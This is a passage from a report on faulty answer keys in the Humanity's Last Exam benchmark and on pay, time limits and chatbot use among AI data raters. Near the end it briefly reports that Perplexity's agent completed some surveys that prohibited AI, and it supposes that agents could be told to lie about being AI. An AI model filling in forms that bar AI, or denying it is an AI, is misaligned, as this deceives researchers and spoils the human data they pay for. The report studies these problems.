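The problem therefore gets worse as models improve. Real models sometimes share an author's mistake, so the filter removes some questions with wrong answer keys. But it also favours ambiguous questions, because a model may read them differently from the author.

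Even a low error rate among contributors could have mattered. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answer keys and all of them advanced, they would have made up 16% of the 13,000 questions that did. This is only a rough illustration, because some attempts were probably altered versions of the same question.

None of this requires anyone to cheat. Experts got nothing for a sound question that the models could solve, but an expert who made an honest mistake went on to the next stage, perhaps believing that the question was especially hard.

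### Five minutes per question

Human reviewers with graduate degrees in their fields were supposed to catch bad questions. In the first round, one to three of them commented on each question. In the second, the organisers and the most thorough reviewers picked the final set. Scale AI reports that the first public release had 3,000 questions.

Reviewers were instructed to check whether the answer was plausible, but they could skip this if they lacked the knowledge or would need more than five minutes to solve the question. The organisers expected a review to take three to five minutes. Many of the questions need graduate-level expertise, so even a specialist in a neighbouring area could hardly verify one in that time.

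The first-round scoring scale also mostly rewarded difficulty. High scores went to challenging questions that required graduate-level knowledge, and no score required the reviewer to have verified the answer. Reviewers who doubted a key could mark the question "unsure", but they had to notice a problem first. In the invented example, they would have to catch 80 of the 100 wrong keys to bring the share of wrong keys back down to the experts' original 10%.

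Phan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. After the release, the organisers opened an error bounty, which invited the public to report wrong answer keys and serious faults in the questions. They checked each report and consulted the question's author where appropriate. They also removed questions that a model could easily answer by searching the web. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, the bounty ran until 21 March 2025, and the organisers fixed the set at 2,500 questions on 3 April.

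### What FutureHouse found

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse used independent experts and Crow, an agent that searches scientific papers, to compare the answer keys with published research. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed literature contradicted about 30% of the keys and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation.

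The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading* puts the first figure at about 29%, or roughly 93 questions. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

One disputed question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson. Metacelsus, in a comment on *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, quoted the question as a sign that the writers had aimed for "gotchas" rather than depth. Oganesson is an artificial element of which laboratories have made only a few atoms, each decaying in about a millisecond or less, and theorists doubt that it would be a gas at room temperature. A model that answered "radon", the rarest noble gas found in nature, would have been marked wrong.

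A second example comes from computer science, which FutureHouse did not audit. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a "draft" model propose words that the main model accepts or rejects. The question asked what share of the proposals the main model should accept if the two models are identical. The original answer key gave less than 100%, because chips may round the two calculations slightly differently. In theory the answer is exactly 100%, because the main model accepts a word with probability min(1, p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the main and draft models give the word, and p equals q when the models are identical. The rounding effect is real, but the key penalises a model for giving the textbook answer.

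The audit can also be wrong. A paper that contradicts the answer key can itself be wrong, and an AI agent can misread a paper or miss the one that answers the question.

### The organisers' reply

In a later version of their paper, Phan and colleagues gave their own estimates of the disagreement rate. Before the release, they had audited two samples of 200 questions. After the first audit, they removed or revised questions with common faults, such as answers that relied on rounded numbers. In the second audit, the rate was 15.4%. In response to FutureHouse, they also had experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found a rate of about 18%.

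| Check | Questions | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | Published evidence contradicts the key | About 29% |
| Organisers, strict count | Biology, chemistry and health | One expert disagrees with the key | 25% |
| Organisers, main count | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement remains after several reviews and the author's reply | About 18% |
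| Organisers, whole exam | Sample of 200 | Disagreement remains after the author's reply | 15.4% |

The choice of rule therefore seems to explain much of the gap between 29% and 18%. Phan and colleagues defend their main count by noting that one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer others had doubted. This is a good reason to use several reviewers, but letting question authors reply may also lower the count, since they have a stake in their own questions.

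The organisers also say that some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, which the literature may not cover. They add that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, so a reviewer who looks for a perfect answer is applying the wrong standard. Both points could justify some of the disputed answers, but they fit poorly with the paper's description of each answer as "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

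Even the lowest estimate, 15.4%, corresponds to about 385 of the 2,500 questions. Its margin of error is about five percentage points because the sample was small. If the answer keys for all of those questions were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 85%.

### Corrections in 2026

In January 2026 the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium published the exam's paper in *Nature*, under the title *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. This version repeats the 15.4% and 18% estimates, but its description of the review no longer mentions the five-minute limit. The paper also says that students from leading American universities solved the sampled questions, so the word "expert" in "expert disagreement rate", its name for the 15.4%, may be generous. It promises a regularly updated version,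 HLE-Rolling, with corrections and new questions.

A month later, Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba released a revision of the whole exam. Outside experts checked each question, several AI models attempted it eight times, and Alibaba's own experts decided whether to keep it. Two independent teams then proposed fixes for faulty questions in fields where answers are easiest to verify.

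| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Many revisions fixed only the worked solution or the formatting, and a question could be "uncertain" only because nobody available had the expertise to judge it. These figures therefore do not mean that 46% of the keys were wrong.

Models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on text-only questions after their wording or answer key was changed. GPT-5.2, for example, rose from 14% to 52% on these questions and from 33% to 43% on the whole text-only set. The 38-point gain on the changed questions raised the overall score by 10 points, which suggests that these questions made up about 26% of the set. Most of the other models' scores imply the same share.

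The higher scores are weaker evidence of better answer keys than they seem. Reviewers saw where models disagreed with a key, and model answers also informed the suggested corrections. Experts made the final decisions, but if model answers swayed them, the new keys would raise model scores even where the old keys were right.

### What could have caused the errors

The selection effect follows from the arithmetic, but the audit does not show how many of the wrong answer keys this effect explains. FutureHouse looked only at finished questions and had no comparable set written without a prize, chosen without the filter or reviewed more slowly. The prize, the filter and the quick review all applied at once, to questions on which even honest experts easily make mistakes.

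The prize may have mattered little, since at most 550 questions could win money and contributors may have cared more about co-authorship. The filter would have favoured wrong answer keys even if nobody had been paid. The organisers note that other well-known datasets have similar disagreement rates, and the older ones they cite did not select questions because AI models failed them. But disagreement about an everyday question or a picture may have different causes from a wrong answer key in biochemistry.

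The organisers could use their own records to have experts check random samples of all the attempted questions, the 13,000 that passed the filter, and the final set. A sharp rise in the share of wrong answer keys after the filter would suggest that the filter favoured questions with wrong keys, and too small a fall after the review would suggest that the review missed too many of them. Testing the effect of the prize would require a new experiment that randomly assigns contributors different rewards.

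### Paying for sound questions

Future organisers can improve the rules without first settling the cause. The simplest change is to pay for validity as well as difficulty, for example by holding back a prize until independent experts reach the same answer as the author. Suppose that double-checking an answer raises its chance of passing this test from 80% to 95%. With a $500 prize, the check is worth $75 to the author. If nobody tests the answer, the check is worth nothing, and it may lead the author to withdraw a question that would have won.

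Verification also needs its own budget. If an expert costs $100 an hour, spending one hour on each of 2,500 questions costs $250,000, or half the exam's prize pool. Some questions would need much longer, or a second expert. Reviewers should ideally solve a question before they see the answer key, since they may accept a wrong answer after reading a plausible solution.

The models' answers can help direct this effort. When several strong models independently give the same answer and it differs from the key, the question may be very hard or the key may be wrong. The exam's filter treated this pattern only as a sign of difficulty. An organiser could send these questions to experts first, along with a random sample of the rest to catch mistakes that the models share with the question writers.

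## What raters report: pay, time limits and the use of chatbots

Unlike the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, the contracting firms that supply raters to AI companies rarely publish their rules, and their contracts often forbid raters to describe the work. Outsiders therefore depend on what raters tell reporters and researchers, on job adverts, and on the companies' replies.

### How firms divide the work

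凤凰网's article about Katya, the content marketer who wrote grading criteria, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. Katya worked for Mercor, which competes with firms such as Surge AI and Scale AI. These firms split the work into many jobs. One rater writes a rubric and another grades it. Others use the rubric to score a chatbot's answers or to write an ideal answer, sometimes with every step of reasoning written out the way a chatbot would show it.

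Some clients want only questions that their model gets wrong, which the firms call "stumpers". Humanity's Last Exam selected questions the same way, so stumpers probably also include too many ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys unless later reviewers catch them. Stumpers are also getting harder to write. The Swedish business site Dagens PS reports that Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge AI, writes problems he is sure no model will solve for two years, then watches ChatGPT answer them in half an hour.

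In larger projects, lawyers, bankers or consultants play the staff of an invented company and produce a hundred or more documents on questions such as whether a mining firm should move into data centres. A second team uses the documents to find tasks that a model fails.

Managers refer to the customer only as "the client", and raters often have to guess what their data are for. This probably adds to the confusion Coyne describes, since a rater who doesn't know a project's purpose can't easily tell whether to apply company policy or give an honest opinion.

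### Pay, and who supplied the figures

Published hourly rates range from about €3 to $400. The top figure comes from recruiters' adverts for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). AWU-CWA, a tech workers' union, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 US data workers in 2025 for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* and found a median rate near the bottom of the range. Dagens PS collected most of the figures in between.

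| Hourly pay | For whom | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | Lawyers | Recruiters' adverts, October 2026 |
| $110 to $250 | Doctors | Mercor's adverts |
| $60 to $150 | Lawyers | Mercor's adverts |
| $111 on average | Mercor's experts | Mercor's website |
| About $125 on average | Mercor's experts | Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody |
| From about $80 | Legal projects | An Italian lawyer who does them |
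| $31 on average | AI trainers in general | Mercor, from three job sites' data |
| $15 (median) | US data workers | The 160 workers in the survey |
| As little as €3 | Data labellers | Workers' posts on LinkedIn |

Several of these sources have an interest in the pay figures they report. Mercor needs to attract applicants, and the low industry average it compiled makes its own rates look generous. People who post about their pay on LinkedIn may do so because it was unusually bad.

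An hourly rate also doesn't show how many hours of work a rater gets. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. At Mercor's average rate of $111 an hour, that is about 1.2 hours of work a day, or a little over eight hours a week. Some contractors must work far more and others hardly at all.

Many raters also spend unpaid time waiting for tasks. Two-thirds of the workers in the US survey waited at their computers for at least three hours a week, and 26% waited for more than eight. Only 30% received any pay for this time. At the survey's medians of $15 an hour and 29 hours a week, another eight hours of unpaid waiting would lower a worker's pay to about $11.80 an hour.

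The Pulitzer Center found in 2025 that raters at the firm Mindrift earn money only for tasks they complete accurately, and that many have waited weeks or months for a task. This is a form of performance-based pay, but raters go unpaid when the firm has no work for them as well as when they make mistakes.

### Time limits

Nearly all the workers in 凤凰网's article said their projects eventually required more work in less time for lower pay. Katya's third project at Mercor gave her harder tasks than her first, with the same time to do them, and paid $8 an hour less. In the US survey, 69% of workers had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of them said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

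Pay for tasks that run over the time limit varies. A worker at Telus, a Google supplier, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about having five minutes to check whether a video broke the rules, even if the video was three hours long. Someone who took ten minutes was paid for five. On some projects at Outlier, a Scale AI platform, a task expired after an hour and the rater was paid nothing. A freelance communications expert told the news site bianet that her client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for any that ran over.

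Suppose a job pays $30 an hour and allows five minutes for a check that takes eight to do properly. These numbers are invented.

| Rule | Hourly earnings from a hasty five-minute check | Hourly earnings from a careful eight-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for all time worked | $30 | $30 |
| Pay stops after five minutes | $30 | $18.75 |
| Task expires after five minutes | $30 | $0 |

Both kinds of limit penalize raters for checking carefully, so they probably lead some people to approve work they haven't finished reading. This is an inference from the pay rules, supported by the Telus worker's statement that the limit made it hard to be accurate. Nobody in these accounts counted the errors.

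Over 60% of the surveyed workers at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because they had too little time, and a third did so every week. If careful raters skip long tasks more often than hasty raters do, the hardest items will end up with the people who check them least carefully.

Others do the work properly and hide how long it took. Chris, a former television writer at Mercor, saw colleagues disappear from a project the day after they mentioned running over the limit. He began switching off the time-tracking software while he read instructions, and when he reached the limit he stopped the clock and finished the task unpaid. The company gets careful work, but its records understate how long that work takes. Managers who rely on those records could easily conclude that the limit is generous and shorten it again. Ho and colleagues recommend testing whether people who take longer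 do better work, and the inaccurate times would spoil that test too.

### Monitoring and the companies' replies

The software Chris used, Insightful, tracks everything a worker does on the computer. Workers may lose pay for time it classes as unproductive, and if they don't type for a few minutes, it asks whether they have been working. Reading a long contract takes little typing, so the software may reward workers for looking busy rather than for reading closely.

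The companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and to stop contractors from cheating by using AI. Futurism cites a Mercor spokeswoman who told *The Wall Street Journal* that some contractors had used AI to rate AI output. The companies sell human expertise, so they have good reason to check that contractors do the work themselves.

Some contractors have gone to court. After a data breach at Mercor, at least seven class-action lawsuits alleged that the company had exposed information such as interview recordings and screenshots of contractors' computers. The plaintiffs also objected to the monitoring and said that Mercor shared the data with clients. Mercor disputes the claims as speculative and says it complies with all relevant laws, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to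 pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time and invasive screen monitoring, though the settlement doesn't establish whether those claims were true.

### Projects that end without notice

Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, and a few days later a manager announced that it was over. In askhoma.pages.dev's *I Work in Hollywood*, a contractor describes a project that was supposed to provide 20 hours of work a week for two months. It provided 10 hours a week for two weeks and then ended one morning. Longer projects can also end abruptly. A consultant for the Russian company Yandex told bianet that he and his 30-person team learned by email that the project they had worked on for two years was over.

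Mercor says contractors choose when and how much to work. Nobody has to accept a task, and many workers in the US survey valued the flexible hours, especially those whose health or family duties rule out an ordinary job. But raters can't work when there are no tasks. The workforce on the communications expert's project tripled, and her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to three hours over her last two weeks.

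Insecurity may weaken one of the main reasons to be careful, the fear of losing future work. In the time-limit example, the three extra minutes cost the rater $1.50, because they could have gone towards the next task. Suppose each careful check lowers the chance of dismissal by one in a thousand, and the rater earns $600 a week. If the rater expects the project to last another ten weeks, each careful check protects 0.001 × $6,000, or $6, of expected pay. If the rater expects it to end in a week, the check protects only 60 cents. This too is an inference, and someone who badly needs the money, as Chris did, may be careful even when the expected gain is small.

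Raters also have an incentive to claim tasks quickly when work is scarce. Katya compared her colleagues to piranhas when new tasks appeared. A rater who stops to consider whether they know enough about the subject may lose the task to someone who claims it without checking. In the US survey, 83% of workers said that at least once a month they got tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

Raters often don't know what standard they have to meet either. Only 14% of the surveyed workers called the criteria for staying in good standing completely clear. Almost a third had been suspended, usually without pay. One fact-checker guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of unusable work. That guess fits the wheelchair-access experiment by Laux and colleagues, where better instructions raised accuracy far more than a bonus did.

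### How far the testimony goes

These accounts include details that a finished dataset can't show, such as unpaid hours, expired tasks and the reasons people skip items. One credible account is enough to show that a practice exists, but none of these sources has the representative sample needed to show how common it is. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found their respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. More than three-quarters of respondents were employees, so their pay is a poor guide to what freelance doctors and lawyers earn. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) describes a survey of data workers in Kenya that has a similar problem because it recruited through a workers' collective.

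Raters' testimony also can't show how much a working condition harms the data. To measure the effect of time limits, for example, a company would have to randomly assign raters different limits and compare how many deliberately planted errors they catch.

### How many raters use chatbots?

凤凰网 describes a retail expert who wrote questions for Mercor that were meant to stump AI models. While she was doing this work, the time allowed for each question fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her question so that they couldn't answer it. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded like AI and, if so, to make it sound more human.

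Her account suggests that tighter time limits lead people to use chatbots, but it can't show how many other raters respond this way. The available estimates of chatbot use come from crowd workers and survey participants.

| When | Who | Task | Evidence | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 44 Mechanical Turk workers | Summarising medical research | Text classifier | 33% to 46% |
| Mid-2023 | 161 Prolific workers | Summarising research | Text classifier | 33% to 35% |
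| Published 2025 | Prolific participants | Open-ended survey questions | Their own word | 34% |
| Mid-2025 | 50 Prolific participants | Five-minute survey | Copying and pasting, and their own word | 8% |
| Mid-2025 | 49 Mechanical Turk participants | The same survey | The same | 84% |

The first estimate of chatbot use comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for an earlier study and on summaries by ChatGPT, then ran it on 46 new ones. It labelled 21 as AI-written at a 50% probability threshold and 15 at a 98% threshold. Five workers' summaries contained no pasted text, and the classifier correctly labelled all five as human-written. With so few summaries, the true share could have been anywhere from about 20% to 61%. The researchers had also picked a task that is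 tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

The 34% comes from Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one that adapted peer prediction to allow for copied AI answers. Zhang's team asked participants about their use of chatbots but did not check the replies against behaviour, as Xu and Malkin (2026) point out in *A Penny for Your Prompts*. People may well under-report their use. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, a follow-up to the Mechanical Turk study, only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of AI use admitted it.

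The last two rows are Xu and Malkin's own estimates. They surveyed people about drones and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted. They counted participants as probable AI users if those participants copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or said they had used AI. The gap between the two platforms is too large to be due to chance, but AI use may not fully explain it. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may be a sign of coordinated accounts.

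In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowds had noticed AI-written ones. This figure doesn't measure how many of the answers were written by AI, and researchers who worried about the problem were probably more likely to respond. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill it in.

None of these figures should be applied directly to expert raters. A lawyer paid $100 an hour has more to lose than someone paid a dollar for a summary, and also faces longer tasks and tighter monitoring. Chatbot use is even harder to detect when raters only click on the better of two answers, because they leave no text to examine. If many raters consult the same chatbot, their errors will be correlated, and extra raters will add little information.

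### What happens when organisers try to stop it

The follow-up study tested several countermeasures on 720 randomly assigned Prolific workers. Asking people directly not to use AI reduced its use, as did blocking copy and paste or showing the text as an image. A direct request combined with an image reduced estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. A gentler request to summarise the text "in your own words" made no clear difference.

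However, people who got the direct request wrote summaries that kept less of the essential information. The researchers suspect that these people avoided reusing phrases from the original, even when they did the work themselves. AI-written summaries kept more of this information than human ones but were more alike. A company that only wants a good summary might not mind AI help, but one that wants to know how people judge or write would not get the human responses it paid for.

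Xu and Malkin also asked some Prolific participants to promise not to use AI. Suspected use fell from four people in 50 to none, which could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting, but by their estimate at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI. Another problem was poor answers, such as "yes" to a question that called for an explanation, which 29.4% of participants gave.

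Speed is an unreliable sign of AI use. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers, 28 named unusually fast completion as a clue. But the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study typically took about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. This difference could be due to chance. Answers to odd questions were a better sign. When asked for the shape of a red ball, most people said "round" or "a circle", while 80% of suspected AI users said "sphere" or "spherical".

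Software agents that can fill in a whole survey may make these clues obsolete. Xu and Malkin tested three in February 2026. Google's Gemini refused every survey. Anthropic's Claude completed some, but refused all 30 times when the survey prohibited AI. Perplexity's agent completed seven of 30 such surveys. The agents usually said they were AI when asked, but a rater could tell an agent to lie, which the researchers did not test.

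Penalties can also hurt honest raters, because no current method identifies AI-written text with certainty. If 8% of raters use chatbots, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of honest raters, about 42% of the people it flags will be innocent. Of the 44 researchers who had found AI-written answers, 17 had rejected submissions and seven had withheld payment. Dagens PS mentions a worker whose account was closed over alleged cheating, with $3,000 of work unpaid. The worker denies cheating.
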